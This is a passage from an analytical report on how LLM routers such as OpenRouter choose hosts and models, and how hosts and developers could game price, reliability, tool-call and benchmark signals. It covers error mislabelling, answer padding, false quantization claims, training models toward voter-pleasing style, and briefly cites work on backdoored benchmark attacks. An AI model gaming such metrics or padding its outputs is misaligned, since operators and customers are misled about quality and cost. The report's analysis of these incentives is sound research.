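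A router's nearest equivalent to a fixed wage is to set a minimum speed and share traffic evenly among the hosts that meet it. The case for this rule assumes that candidates do some good work unprompted, which is plausible for a company protecting a well-known name but less so for an anonymous host with thin margins. The case also weakens when work on one task improves another. If a host's machines are so overloaded that it both answers slowly and cuts answers short, rewarding speed may improve both speed and completeness.

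### When every change is a trick

Research on strategic classification makes a gloomier assumption, that whatever a candidate changes in response to a rule is manipulation. Moritz Hardt, Nimrod Megiddo and colleagues set it out in *Strategic Classification* (2015) as a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a rule $f$ that accepts (+1) or rejects (−1). A Contestant with features $x$ then presents whichever features $y$ maximize

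$$f(y) - c(x, y),$$

where $c(x,y)$ is the cost of changing $x$ into $y$. The Jury tries to accept those who deserved it before they changed anything.

Suppose a router wants to list only hosts whose true score is at least 70. A host can fake extra points, but each one lowers its payoff by 0.1. Being listed raises its payoff from −1 to +1, so it will fake up to 20 points. If the router sets the cutoff at 70, hosts with true scores as low as 50 can get in. A cutoff of 90 admits only hosts with true scores of at least 70, but a host with a true score of 75 must then fake 15 points to be listed, which lowers its payoff by 1.5 and helps nobody.

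Raising the bar works here because faking a point has the same cost for every host. If a large host could fake points at half the cost, it would clear the bar of 90 with a true score of 50. Hardt and colleagues have an efficient method for finding the most accurate rule when costs have a simple structure that they call separable. They proved that the general problem is NP-hard, so no fast method solves every case unless P = NP. The theorem holds for a finite population $X$ whose members are equally likely, even if the costs behave like distances and the Jury knows who deserves acceptance. For any constant $\eta > 0$, it is NP-hard to come within $1/|X|^{\eta}$ of the best achievable accuracy. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that no polynomial-time method can always find even a rule that no small change would improve, unless P = PLS. Most theorists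 doubt both equalities.

Both theorems concern the worst case, so an operator with 80 hosts and a handful of signals may still find a good rule by trial and error. In practice, the operator should check whether some candidates can fake a signal much more easily than others, because no single threshold would suit both groups.

### Why always choosing the best candidate can backfire

Candidates respond to each other as well as to the selection rule, and search researchers have studied this most closely. Search engines traditionally rank documents by how likely they are to be relevant, which is called the probability ranking principle. A router follows the same principle when it sends each request to the model most likely to answer well. This is the best policy if the candidates never change.

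*A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting* (Ben Basat, Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2017) proved that ranking documents by their probability of relevance can be worse than the alternatives once writers respond to the ranking. The proof assumes that writers gain exactly as much as their readers do, so it doesn't involve any cheating. Suppose two developers each choose one specialty, and the router receives as many requests about coding as about contracts.

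| Value to users if the developer specializes in | Coding | Contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Developer B | 0.99 | 0.01 |

If the best model always gets the request, A picks coding, where it wins every time. B can't win any coding requests, so it takes contracts, and users get 1.00 + 0.01 = 1.01. If A had taken contracts and B had taken coding, users would have got 1.98.

The router can achieve this by choosing at random, with equal odds, whenever two models are nearly equal. If both developers chose coding, A would then get only half the requests, worth 0.50. A earns 0.99 by moving to contracts, which leaves coding to B. Neither developer gains by moving again, so the router doesn't have to choose at random.

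Theorists measure this loss by the "price of anarchy", the value of the best possible arrangement divided by the value of the worst stable one. In the example, it is 1.96. Ben Basat and colleagues proved that when authors differ in ability, ranking by relevance can push the ratio arbitrarily close to 2 but never above it. With two authors, a coin-tossing rule keeps the ratio at or below 1.683. No rule based only on the topic each author wrote about can guarantee a ratio below 1.5.

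They also found that the traditional principle, ranking by relevance, is sometimes the best rule. If each document covers one topic and two authors write equally well on every topic, it guarantees a ratio of at most 1.5, and no other rule guarantees a lower one. Randomizing helps again when one document can cover two topics nearly as well as two separate documents would. All these versions assume that users look only at the top result, which fits a router that picks one model. They also assume that abilities are fixed, although a developer can train a model to get better at contracts.

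Choosing partly at random may also discourage cheating. *The Ranking Game* (Ben Basat and Kravi, 2016) simulated authors who could stuff their pages with keywords, and randomized ranking did well in that simulation. OpenRouter already has some of this randomness because it picks hosts by a weighted draw, whereas a learned router with a fixed threshold sends every close case to the same model.

Whether competitors ever settle down depends on how theorists model them. *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Information Retrieval Games* (2018) proves that under the traditional principle, authors who keep improving their own position reach a state where nobody gains by changing alone. *The Search for Stability* (2023) adds a penalty for straying from the document an author would have preferred to write, and describes a two-author case where no such state exists. The two keep outdoing each other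 until the top rank is no longer worth the penalty. One then moves back toward their preferred document, the other does the same, and the cycle restarts. Two hosts could repeatedly add and remove machines in the same way, without either gaming the selection rule.

### Contests between authors

Researchers can't easily observe such responses on the web, where many things change at once, so some have organized contests. In *Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory* (2017), Raifer, Raiber and colleagues had 52 students compete for course credit in 31 matches, nearly all with five competitors. Each match was about one query, such as "used car parts". Over eight rounds, students wrote texts of up to 150 words, saw how the previous round's texts had ranked, and revised their own. They never learned the ranking method, which combined 25 features and penalized texts that human judges considered stuffed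 with keywords.

The losers imitated the winners. Among texts that lost at least four rounds in a row before winning, features such as the share of query words moved towards the winners' values, whether they had started above or below them. Imitation was regular enough to predict results. When the lead in a match changed, a program without access to the ranking formula used measurements of how each loser's text had changed to classify texts as winners or losers with 87.8% accuracy, compared with 75.3% for guessing that every text would lose.

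Raifer and colleagues also proved that imitation is rational for authors who know only past rankings. Their theorem assumes that texts lie along a scale, that rank is highest at one point and falls on either side, that changing a text carries a small penalty, and that each author minimizes the worst possible regret. Under these assumptions, losers move towards the last winner and winners stay put. The contest's real ranking formula had no single peak, but the students behaved much as if it did.

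The share of relevant texts fell over the eight rounds, but the organizers caused some of this decline, so it can't all be attributed to competition. From the second round, they rewarded texts for differing from a relevant example they had supplied, and students responded by adding noise and irrelevant material. The trend in keyword stuffing is more suggestive of harm from competition. Stuffing declined until the fifth round, when the organizers raised the reward for first place from two thirds of a point to a full point and stopped rewarding fourth and fifth place. It then rose in every later round, although the ranking still penalized it.

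More recent contests have used language models in place of students. Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues (2025), in *CSP*, ran 30-round contests among small models such as Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, each playing a character such as an English teacher or a professional editor. They compared some of these with a seven-round contest among students, with four authors per match in both. By the seventh round, the averages were similar, with 3.8 different texts per match for the students and 3.6 or 3.75 for the models. The model contests continued past that point, and in five-author matches between copies of Gemma, only about half the texts were eventually distinct.

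Human judges rated the models' winning texts at 2.3 to 2.7 out of 3 and the students' at about 2.1, so competitors can copy each other and still produce good texts. Telling the models not to copy each other made their texts more varied but slightly lower in quality and relevance. The choice of author model affected the results more than the choice of ranking formula. However, all the authors in a match ran the same model, which probably made their texts more alike than those of real competitors would be.

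These authors relied on prompts alone. *RLRF* (2025) trained language models on feedback from a ranker, and the trained models beat the prompted ones. Authors may also gain just by using a language model. *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) cites findings that rankers built on language models favor text written by language models. A router that reads candidates' self-descriptions could have the same bias.

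### Whether the winning score still means quality

Texts can also become less informative to the ranker without becoming alike. In *CHASE*, Gao, Su and colleagues (2026) had one language model rank documents in six fields, including retail, news and debate. Each round, a program found the five features that best distinguished the winners, and a second model rewrote about 29% of the losing documents to match them, with instructions to preserve the facts. A third model graded quality. After 20 rounds, closeness to the winning features correlated less with quality in all six fields. The correlation fell from 0.202 to 0.095 in web search, and by an average of 0.068 across all fields.

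Rewriting alone doesn't seem to explain the drop. When the researchers aimed the rewrites at random features in three of the fields, the correlation changed by +0.001, +0.014 and −0.036, compared with −0.047, −0.065 and −0.104 in the main experiment. But the correlations were weak from the start, and quality barely changed in several fields and rose in retail. Unlike the texts in the contests, the documents hardly became more alike, probably in part because the contest authors could read and copy the winning texts, whereas the rewriting model received only targets for measurable features such as length.

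A router's operator should track whether a signal still predicts separately judged quality, because average quality can hold steady even as the signal stops distinguishing good candidates from bad ones.

### One winning style or many specialists

Together, the contests and the theory suggest that candidates will converge fastest where losers can see what won and everyone competes on one score. A tool maker can read a rival's description of its tool and copy it the same day. Developers can study a rival model's answers and train towards the same style, but this takes longer. A host can't see how a rival has set up its machines, so it has less to imitate.

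Choosing a model separately for each kind of request gives developers a reason to specialize, but the coding and contracts example shows that this isn't always enough. Deciding close calls at random strengthens that reason. An operator could also reward difference directly. *Search results diversification in competitive search* (Mordo, Reinman and colleagues, 2025) studies rankings that consider diversity as well as relevance, so a candidate that copies the leader loses part of its score. But if difference itself earns traffic, some candidates will differ in ways that help nobody, like the students who padded their texts with noise.

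### Simulated marketplaces

A simulated market can show how traffic builds up over time. In *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics*, Kim, Salemi and colleagues (2026) gave ten simulated users a choice of six models for 500 factual questions. After each answer, the user updated their preference for that model based on whether the answer was correct. A seventh model then entered, and the simulation ran for the same length again. The researchers compared each model's share of the questions with a "fair" share proportional to its benchmark score.

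| Late entrant | Benchmark score | Fair share | Actual share | Concentration before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 60.2 | 28.9% | 36.0% | 1,941 → 2,430 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 27.6 | 13.2% | 12.0% | 3,177 → 3,789 |

The last column is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared percentage shares, which reaches 10,000 when one seller has the whole market. Qwen3 already had more than half of the traffic when DeepSeek entered, and its share grew further to 57.8%, twice its fair share. Llama 3.3 had almost the same benchmark score as DeepSeek but finished with less than half as much traffic in both simulations.

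Kim and colleagues take such gaps as evidence that benchmarks predict market success poorly. With only ten users, a few lucky early answers could explain some of the gaps. The fair share is also an odd standard, since a user who knew the scores and cared only about correct answers would send every question to Qwen3. A share above the "fair" one may just mean that users are learning which model answers correctly more often.

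For a router designer, the larger problem is that the seven models never adapt by retraining, cutting their prices or rewriting their descriptions. Users also see at once whether an answer is correct, so a model can't gain by merely looking good. The contests do have authors who adapt, but they have no customers who leave. An operator could combine the two approaches by adding candidates that can spend effort on either service or tricks, and by giving the simulated router only the signals that the real one would have.

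## Setting rules for price, speed and reliability

OpenRouter changed its default rule for choosing among hosts of the same model twice in 2026. The original rule was based on price and recent outages. In March the company added checks on tool calls, and by November it was estimating what a good response would cost at each host. Each version gave hosts a different easy way to gain traffic, though nobody has shown that a host deliberately used one.

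### Weighting by the inverse square of price

Under the old rule, OpenRouter first set aside any host with significant outages in the past 30 seconds. It then picked at random among the cheapest of the remaining hosts, with odds proportional to 1 divided by the square of the price. If host $i$ charges $p_i$, its share of the requests is

$$s_i = \frac{1/p_i^2}{\sum_j 1/p_j^2}.$$

Suppose three stable hosts charge $1, $2 and $3 per million tokens. Their weights are 1, 1/4 and 1/9. The $2 host then cuts its price to $1.50.

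| Host | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 73% | 64% |
| $2, then $1.50 | 18% | 29% |
| $3 | 8% | 7% |

The middle host's revenue rises about 17%, from 36.7 to 42.9 cents for every million tokens that customers request from the three hosts together. It has to process 56% more tokens to earn that, so the price cut raises its profit only if its costs are low enough.

A 1% price cut changes a host's revenue by about $(1-2s)$%, where $s$ is its share of traffic. A host therefore gains revenue by cutting its price if it has less than half the traffic, and by raising it if it has more. The $1 host would maximize its revenue at about $1.66, so the rule favors cheap hosts without pushing prices down indefinitely.

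Costs set the limit for the smaller hosts. If a million tokens cost a host $c$ to produce, and $S$ is the sum of its rivals' weights, its most profitable price is

$$p_{\text{best}} = c + \sqrt{c^2 + 1/S}.$$

For the middle host, $1/S$ is 0.9, so its best price is $2 if its cost is 77.5 cents and $1.50 if its cost is 45 cents. Moving from the higher cost and price to the lower ones raises its profit from 22.5 to 30 cents. The host could lower its cost by keeping its machines busier, but it could also use heavier quantization, cut long answers short, or lay off the engineer who repairs faults. It gets the same traffic whichever it does, unless customers notice a drop in quality and exclude it.

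### Failures that count against a host

Measuring reliability requires deciding which failures are the host's fault. Reliability still looks harder to fake than quality, because a request either gets a response or doesn't. OpenRouter's *Provider Integration*, a guide for hosts, describes uptime bands that apply once a host has received 100 requests. A host with at least 95% uptime gets normal traffic, one with 80–94% gets lower priority, and one below 80% serves only as a fallback. Server errors and answers that break off midway lower a host's uptime. Malformed requests from customers don't affect it, and neither do refusals with the code 429, which means the host is out of capacity. OpenRouter tracks those refusals separately.

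These exceptions are reasonable, since no host can prevent a customer's mistake and a quick refusal lets the router try elsewhere. But the host's own software chooses the status code. Suppose 520 of 10,000 requests end in server errors. Uptime is 94.8%, and the host loses priority. If its software reports 30 of those failures as customer errors, uptime passes 95%. This mislabeling is a forecast, but the router's operator could easily check for it by sending some of the rejected requests to another host, where a truly malformed request should also fail.

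Some failures return no error code. Moustafa (2026), in *So you want to use OpenRouter?*, describes running Olly, an AI assistant for iMessage that has sent about six million messages through open models on OpenRouter. Some responses had a success code but no answer. In one, the model produced 345 tokens, all in the field meant for its private reasoning. The fault was probably in the model or the software around it, but a measure of uptime based on error codes would count the response as a success.

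### Exacto and Auto Exacto

OpenRouter began checking the content of some responses in August 2025. It checked whether each tool call was valid JSON (a standard format for structured data), used a tool the customer had offered, and had inputs that matched that tool's specification. *Provider Variance* (Clark, 2025) announced Exacto that October, a service that used the results to pick approved hosts for each of five open models.

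To get on the list, a host had to be among the most accurate at tool calling. Its copy of the model also had to call tools about as often as other copies did, and customers must not have excluded the host too often. The frequency rule stops a host from reducing its errors by having the model attempt fewer calls. The exclusions are useful because customers decide them, although a rival could open accounts to exclude a competitor. Clark says OpenRouter had thousands of such preferences for each model, so the rival would need many accounts.

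OpenRouter also tried to make the comparison fair by limiting the influence of large customers, comparing the same app across hosts, and checking that the tools were similarly complex. *Auto Exacto* (Oliva, 2026) reports that the approved hosts scored 10–20% higher than default routing on two tests of tool use. But staff had to update the lists by hand, and customers had to add ":exacto" to a model's name to use the service.

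Auto Exacto, introduced in March 2026, removed both limitations for requests that include tools. About every five minutes, it reassesses each host's throughput, its record on the three checks, and its scores on two benchmarks that OpenRouter runs itself. The benchmarks are TAU-Bench Airline, which simulates airline customer service, and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

For each model and signal, the system finds the median across hosts and the median absolute deviation, which is the typical distance from that median. Suppose seven hosts have tool-call error rates of 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.5, 1.8, 2.0 and 8.0%. The median is 1.5. The distances from it are 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0, 0.3, 0.5 and 6.5, and their median is 0.3. A cutoff three deviations above the median would be 2.4%, and only the last host exceeds it. A cutoff three standard deviations above the mean would be over 9% and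 miss that host, because its own error rate raises both the mean and the standard deviation.

OpenRouter then sorts hosts into three tiers. Those with enough data and no abnormal signal go first, those with too little data go in the middle, and outliers go last. Within each tier, it kept the old order, including the preference for low prices. Oliva says the company chose tiers over a single combined score because tiers are easier to understand and debug.

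Oliva compared the new routing with the old for four models.

| Model | Tool-call errors | Score on TAU-Bench Airline |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | Down 88% | In line with the developer's own endpoint |
| GLM-4.7 | Down 80% | In line with the developer's own endpoint |
| gpt-oss-120b | Down 36%, from 5.6% to 3.5% | 53% → 55% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Down 16% | 69% → 74% |

The error rates come from about two days of traffic, and OpenRouter chose the models, so the exact percentages may not last. The improvement is easy to believe because the system moved requests away from the hosts that made the most errors. DeepSeek's errors fell least, yet its benchmark score rose most, so the format of a tool call may be a poor guide to whether the model completes the task.

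### How hosts may respond to a relative cutoff

Auto Exacto penalized hosts that were much worse than others. It gave hosts little reason to be better than average, since those in the top tier still competed on price. Hosts that can save money by lowering quality will probably settle just inside the cutoff. In the example, the host with 1.0% errors could let its error rate more than double without losing its place.

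If many hosts do this, the cutoff moves too. Suppose the four hosts in the middle let their error rates rise to 2.1, 2.2, 2.3 and 2.4%, all within the old limit. The median is now 2.2% and the typical deviation is 0.2 percentage points, so the new cutoff is 2.8% and the hosts can let their error rates rise again. The drift slows if the hosts bunch together, because that shrinks the deviation, but the formula doesn't reverse it. An honest host could also become an outlier on another signal, such as throughput, if its rivals all got faster by cutting corners.

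Operators can stop the drift by adding a fixed standard. Where a model's developer also hosts it, the operator could use the developer's endpoint as the reference and require other hosts to stay within a few points of it. OpenRouter stores the median, deviation and cutoff each time it recalculates them, so it could also check whether the standard had slipped over several months.

A host in the bottom tier has a reason to start again under a new name, because new hosts enter the middle tier. Web spammers gained from new domains in the same way. OpenRouter has only about 80 hosts, so it can prevent this by giving each new endpoint its owner's record until the endpoint has its own.

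Hosts may also learn to pass the three checks without producing useful calls, like the host in the earlier example that filled in missing dates. Unlike the original Exacto list, Auto Exacto's checks don't measure how often a model calls tools. When a host's software fails to recognize a difficult call and returns it as ordinary text, there is no tool call to check, so the error rate doesn't rise. The airline benchmark should detect this if it happens often, as long as the host treats the benchmark's requests like any others.

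### Why hosts of the same model differ

OpenRouter, which sees more of the hosts' traffic than any outsider, thinks poor service is usually unintentional, though the discussion so far has treated it as a host's choice. Clark wrote in 2025 that the company didn't believe any of its hosts had ever intentionally compromised a model's quality. Oliva blames most differences in tool calling on faulty parsers.

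A language model produces only text, so to use a tool it writes the tool's name and inputs in a format it learned in training. A program called a parser then has to find this text and convert it into data the customer's software can use. Each family of models has its own format, so the open-source engines that most hosts use to run models, such as vLLM and SGLang, need new parsing code when a new format appears. If the parser misses a tool call, the customer sees raw markup instead of an answer. Moustafa found that this happened much more often with some hosts than with others.

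The timing supports this explanation. The developer Moonshot had code for both engines ready on the day it released Kimi K2, but fixing the remaining faults took weeks. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b on August 5, 2025, and six days later tests by the firm Artificial Analysis found large differences between hosts. By September most hosts had similar scores. A host degrading the model to save money would have had no reason to stop after a month unless somebody complained.

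The same host can also score poorly on one model and well on another. OpenRouter publishes each host's benchmark scores, and Moustafa collected them for two open models on September 7, 2026. On DeepSeek V4 Flash, 28 of 32 hosts scored between 84% and 90% on GPQA Diamond, and the other four, including DigitalOcean, scored between 70% and 76%. DigitalOcean came second on GLM 5.3 Flash.

| Host | DeepSeek V4 Flash, GPQA | GLM 5.3 Flash, GPQA |
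|---|---|---|
| The model's developer | 90.2% | 87.0% |
| DigitalOcean | 75.3% | 89.6% |
| Wafer | 84.1% | 90.2% |
| Sail Research | 70.8% | 50.7% |

A company that degraded every model to save money would score badly in both columns. DigitalOcean's results look more like a mistake in setting up one model. Sail Research scored badly in both, but its tool-use score on DeepSeek was normal (75.2%), which fits a problem with long reasoning, perhaps a limit on how long the model can reason. The scores are averages over 32 days, and the DeepSeek version seems to date from July 31, so the averages include some of the weeks when hosts are usually still fixing a new model.

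Moustafa also ran his own tests, sending three small pictures to five hosts of the vision model Qwen3.5 122B. Four hosts got all three right, while DeepInfra's endpoint got all three wrong. It read the letter K as an R, identified a plain red picture as blue, and misread the word "umbrella". With another model, MiniMax M3, Venice and Together replied that they had received no image. Every other host, including the developer, named the wrong color, so that error came from the model. In a further test, he asked 23 hosts of DeepSeek V4 Flash for low, high and maximum reasoning effort. Most adjusted the length of their reasoning, but DigitalOcean, GMICloud, Mancer and Venice did not. These tests were small, with three attempts per setting in the last one, but one test is enough to show that a host can't process images.

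None of this evidence proves good faith. OpenRouter depends on its hosts and has a commercial reason to speak well of them. A host also decides how many engineers to assign to a faulty parser, and under the price-weighted rule it lost no traffic if the repair was slow. Neglect can therefore be a response to the rule even when nobody intends to deceive. Moving traffic away from a faulty endpoint is right whatever the cause, but the cause matters a great deal if the operator wants to fine a host or accuse it publicly.

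### Declared quantization

Many customers suspect quantization first. Moustafa filtered hosts by their declared quantization for a month before comparing the declarations with the benchmark scores. The table gives medians and ranges calculated from his figures for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

| Declared format | Hosts | GPQA Diamond | TAU-Bench Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 5 | 87.9% (70.8–89.1) | 74.1% (71.7–75.4) |
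| 8-bit | 11 | 89.0% (70.5–90.0) | 75.4% (70.8–76.6) |
| Unknown | 10 | 87.6% (75.3–90.2) | 75.0% (58.4–81.3) |

One 8-bit host and one "unknown" host have no TAU-Bench score. The typical 4-bit host scored about one point below the typical 8-bit host on each test, but hosts with the same declared format differed by as much as 23 points. Morph, the only host to declare 16 bits, scored 85.8% and 74.9%, below the 8-bit median on both tests. The best host, the developer's own endpoint, was in the "unknown" group, so a customer who insisted on 8 bits would have excluded it.

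A one-point difference in a single run could be due to chance. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so the score of a host that gets 88% right on average will typically vary by 2.3 points from one run to the next. A real difference that small could still exist, but the declaration is nearly useless for finding bad hosts.

OpenRouter's statements about quantization are not entirely consistent. Its guide for programmers warns about heavily quantized versions and gives sample code that excludes DeepInfra. Yet Clark had reported that DeepInfra was quite competitive on DeepSeek 3.1 despite being the only host using 4 bits, and Oliva found that quantization alone had no measurable effect on tool calls. Both positions can be right, because the method of quantization matters as well as the number of bits. Moonshot published Kimi K2's official weights in a 4-bit format, so a host that uses 4 bits for that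 model isn't reducing their precision.

Declared quantization is worse than uninformative as a routing signal because it rewards dishonest hosts. Hosts write their own declarations and can change them for free. If customers filter for 8 bits, a 4-bit host loses business unless it falsely declares 8. Heavier use of the filter would probably lead to more false or missing declarations, unless the operator tests whether hosts serve what they declare.

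### What a good response costs

OpenRouter replaced the price-weighted default in the fall of 2026. Plushcap's *OpenRouter Blog*, an index of the company's posts, lists "How we rebuilt provider routing for better, faster inference", dated October 28. In November, OpenRouter said the new default considers six things it measures in recent traffic: effective price, throughput, the wait for the first token, refusals for lack of capacity, other failures, and whether tool calls are well formed.

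The effective price fixes a fault in the old rule, which was based on list prices. Many hosts charge less for text that is already in their cache, so the host with the lowest list price may not be the cheapest to use. Suppose a request has 10,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. Host X charges 20 cents per million tokens for input and 80 cents for output, and has none of the input in its cache. Host Y charges 25 and 90 cents, but has 80% of the input in its cache and charges only 5 cents per million tokens for that part. The request costs 0.28 cents at X and 0.18 cents at Y, but the old rule would have favored X because its list prices are lower.

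A faster host can now charge more and still win the request. The router splits most of the traffic among the hosts close to the best, and sends none to a host whose errors or refusals are far worse than its rivals' until that host recovers. The router also estimates how much load each host can take and sends the excess elsewhere, so a host that attracts customers with a low price can't sell much more than its machines can serve.

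The new rule measures results that customers care about, which removes some of the easiest tricks. Hosts no longer gain from combining a low list price with poor caching, or from refusing requests they would rather not serve. But five of the six inputs measure cost, speed or whether the request succeeded, and the sixth checks only the format of tool calls. The rule doesn't include the benchmark scores that Auto Exacto used, so a host could score well on all six inputs by giving fast, cheap answers in plain text, even if those answers were wrong.

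Three further responses seem likely. They are forecasts, and innocent causes could produce the same numbers.

Longer answers may raise measured speed, because OpenRouter counts output tokens per second from end to end, including the wait before the answer starts. Suppose a host waits one second and then produces 100 tokens per second. A 200-token answer takes three seconds, or 67 tokens per second. If the host's copy of the model pads the answer to 400 tokens, it takes five seconds, or 80 tokens per second. The customer waits longer and pays for twice as much output, but the host's measured speed rises by 20%. Being paid by the token gives the host another reason to allow padding. A router that compared the price of whole answers would count the padding against the host, while one that compared the price per token might not. Oliva reported in March that OpenRouter occasionally saw a host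 use 30% more tokens than the median on the same benchmark tasks. The company investigated such cases but didn't use them in routing decisions, and noted that loops or a quirk in the host's engine could be responsible.

Hosts may shorten the wait for the first token by sending a filler word such as "Certainly" before the real work begins. An operator could instead time complete answers to a fixed set of requests, which would also expose padding.

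A host's effective price depends partly on who its customers are. Agents tend to send the same long instructions repeatedly, so a host that serves many agents will find more text in its cache and look cheaper to everyone. A host could create that advantage by sending repetitive requests to itself through the router and getting most of the money back. Oliva mentions a similar problem with tool calls, where one host mainly served users of a coding program and another served a demonstration app. OpenRouter built its benchmarks partly because ordinary traffic didn't allow a clean comparison.

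Customers can choose a different rule, and hosts will respond to that as well. If a customer sorts by price, OpenRouter always tries the cheapest host first, so a host that undercuts its rivals by a fraction of a cent gets all the first attempts. Under the weighted draw, the same cut brings only slightly more traffic. Customers can also set a minimum speed, either for the median request or for a stricter percentile, measured over the past five minutes. The stricter percentile is harder to game, because a host that serves 60% of requests quickly and the rest slowly has a fast median but fails a minimum that 90% of requests must meet.

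### Price competition as a game

An operator who changes a routing rule also changes the prices that hosts will want to charge. Guo, Bai and Jin (2025), in *Pricing Online LLM Services with Data-Calibrated Stackelberg Routing Game*, built a model of this kind of decision. In a Stackelberg game, a leader moves first and followers respond, so the leader has to anticipate them. The leader here is one provider choosing a price. The followers are customers, such as large apps, who then divide their requests among all the providers. Customer $i$ needs $D_i$ tokens, sends $f_{ij}$ of them to provider $j$, and chooses the split that minimizes

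$$C_i = \sum_j f_{ij}\,(w_p\,p_j + w_q\,Q_j + w_d\,d_{ij} - b_j), \qquad \sum_j f_{ij} = D_i.$$

Here $p_j$ is the price, $d_{ij}$ the delay, and $b_j$ the value customers see in the provider's quality and brand. $Q_j$ is congestion, the provider's total traffic divided by its capacity. The weights $w$ measure how much customers care about each factor. Because of congestion, each customer's best split depends on what the others do, but Guo and colleagues prove that for any set of prices, exactly one split leaves no customer wanting to change. The leader can therefore calculate its traffic at each price and pick the price that earns the most.

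For example, suppose an app needs 100 million tokens and can split them between two equally good providers, each with a capacity of 100 million. The app dislikes a full provider as much as an extra $1 per million tokens. If the leader charges $p_1$ per million tokens and its rival charges $p_2$, the leader receives $50 + 25(p_2 - p_1)$ million tokens. When the rival charges $1, the leader earns $50 by matching that price, but $56.25 by charging $1.50 and serving 37.5 million tokens. The leader keeps enough traffic to earn more at the higher price because the rival becomes more crowded as the app sends it more tokens.

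To apply this to a real market, Guo and colleagues collected three months of OpenRouter data on 20 popular AI models and 20 apps, and adjusted the weights and the values $b_j$ to fit the observed traffic. The fitted market model explained about 90% of the variation in a market of coding apps ($R^2 = 0.898$). Finding the exact best price takes a long time when there are many providers, so they trained a neural network to keep the most important rivals and merge the others into one. The resulting prices earned more than 95% of the best possible profit and took less than 5% as long to compute as the exact solution.

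That 95% was calculated within the pricing model, and no provider tried the prices on real customers. The model defines profit as price times traffic and leaves out the cost of running the machines, so its recommended price would be the same for an efficient host and a wasteful one. Most of the providers also offer different AI models rather than hosting the same one. Customers have stronger preferences between Claude and DeepSeek than between two hosts of DeepSeek, so hosts probably have less room to raise prices than the results suggest.

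The rivals' prices also stay fixed while the leader chooses. In the example, the rival would respond to $1.50 by raising its own price from $1 to $1.75. If each keeps responding to the other, both end up at $2, partly because the app has no option to buy less. Real prices on OpenRouter change often. *OpenRouter price changes* (overfeed.news, 2026) counted 732 changes to listed prices in the 90 days to November 19, with a median size of 21%. Open models accounted for 97% of them, and about four in ten returned to an earlier price. This pattern could come from hosts reacting to each other or from hosts joining and leaving. The data can't distinguish these explanations because overfeed.news recorded only the prices.

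The model's most important limitation for gaming is that $b_j$ stays the same when a provider cuts quality. A host that secretly degraded an AI model and lowered its price would therefore gain traffic indefinitely, as it would under the inverse-square rule. To forecast gaming, an operator would have to let hosts choose quality as well as price, and let customers discover quality cuts after a delay. The operator would also have to replace the customers' choice of how to split traffic with its own routing rule, and have several hosts set prices at once, which Guo and colleagues plan to add.

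## Choosing quality scores that developers will train towards

A router can measure price and speed itself, but it also needs an estimate of how good each model's answers are. Operators usually get this estimate from benchmarks, public votes, usage figures or a predictor trained on past comparisons. Developers can see most of these scores and train their models to raise them.

### Benchmarks and usage rankings

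A benchmark is a fixed set of questions, usually with known answers, and developers can train on the questions once they are public. *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models* (Suri, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) examined 24 leaderboards. Fifteen used fixed tests, and ten of those had published the test data. Removing exact copies of the questions from the training data doesn't solve the problem. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which training on reworded or translated questions also inflated scores. The paper also warns of a security risk, because developers have a reason to use a tampered training set if it raises their benchmark scores.

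Usage rankings record what customers choose, but they can also reward low prices and long answers. OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* orders models by tokens processed, so if two models each handle a million requests, and one uses 500 tokens per request and the other 2,000, the second looks four times as popular. In the ranking for the week to December 7, 2026, a free Nvidia model was ninth. Tencent's Hy4 flash was fifth, although its usage had fallen 65% in a week. Its answers are unlikely to have become that much worse, so a price change, the end of a promotion or the loss of a large customer is a more likely explanation.

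A developer could inflate its model's usage by buying its own tokens, but making the model write more is easier, and customers pay for the extra tokens. The number of customers who stay with a model after trying several others would be a harder score to inflate.

### How votes train a router

The best-known source of votes is Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. A visitor types any request, gets answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. *RouteLLM* (Ong, Almahairi and colleagues, 2024) trained its routers on about 80,000 of these comparisons. They involved 64 models, so most pairs of models had been compared only rarely. The paper therefore sorted the models into ten tiers by Arena score, and treated the top two tiers as strong and the third as weak. It kept the requests and the winners but left out the answers.

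Bias in the votes can enter this data in two ways. First, if a developer raises its model's Arena score enough to move it up a tier, every vote involving that model may get a different label. Second, the router learns from the votes which requests need a strong model. Suppose careful graders would prefer the strong model's answers on 70% of questions about contracts. The weak model's developer then trains it to write longer answers with headings and bold text, which voters like enough that the strong model's win rate falls to 56%. A router with a threshold of 0.6 used to send these questions to the strong model, but after retraining on the new votes it sends them to the weak one, whose answers are no more accurate than before. The training data doesn't include the answers, so nobody can use it to check whether the headings made the difference.

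Votes can also mislead a router because voters ask about different things than its customers do. Ong and colleagues tested their routers on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. A router that chose at random had to send 50% of the questions to the strong model to close half of the quality gap between the two models. Routers trained on votes alone had to send 45–56%, hardly better than chance. Adding about 1,500 exam questions with known answers, less than 2% of the training data, reduced this to 35–41%.

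Ong and colleagues also paid about $700 for some 120,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4. These helped on school math problems, which have right answers, so GPT-4's judgments contained real information. They helped even more on MT Bench, a set of open-ended questions where a language model grades the answers. Some of that larger gain may be only because the two AI judges favor similar answers.

Arena's *Introducing Max* reports that the company built its own router, Max, using more than 5 million votes, and that Max then came first in Arena's battles with a score of 1500. Votes both trained and graded Max, so its first place doesn't show whether it picks more accurate answers or just answers that voters like. On ordinary benchmarks, for which Arena hadn't specifically optimized it, Max did about as well as the best single models. In May 2026, Arena made Max the default for all kinds of request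 in its direct chat. A model that pleases voters can receive a large share of a router's requests. Arena's *Multimodal Max* reports that the router sent 62% of requests about images to a single OpenAI model.

### How votes become ratings

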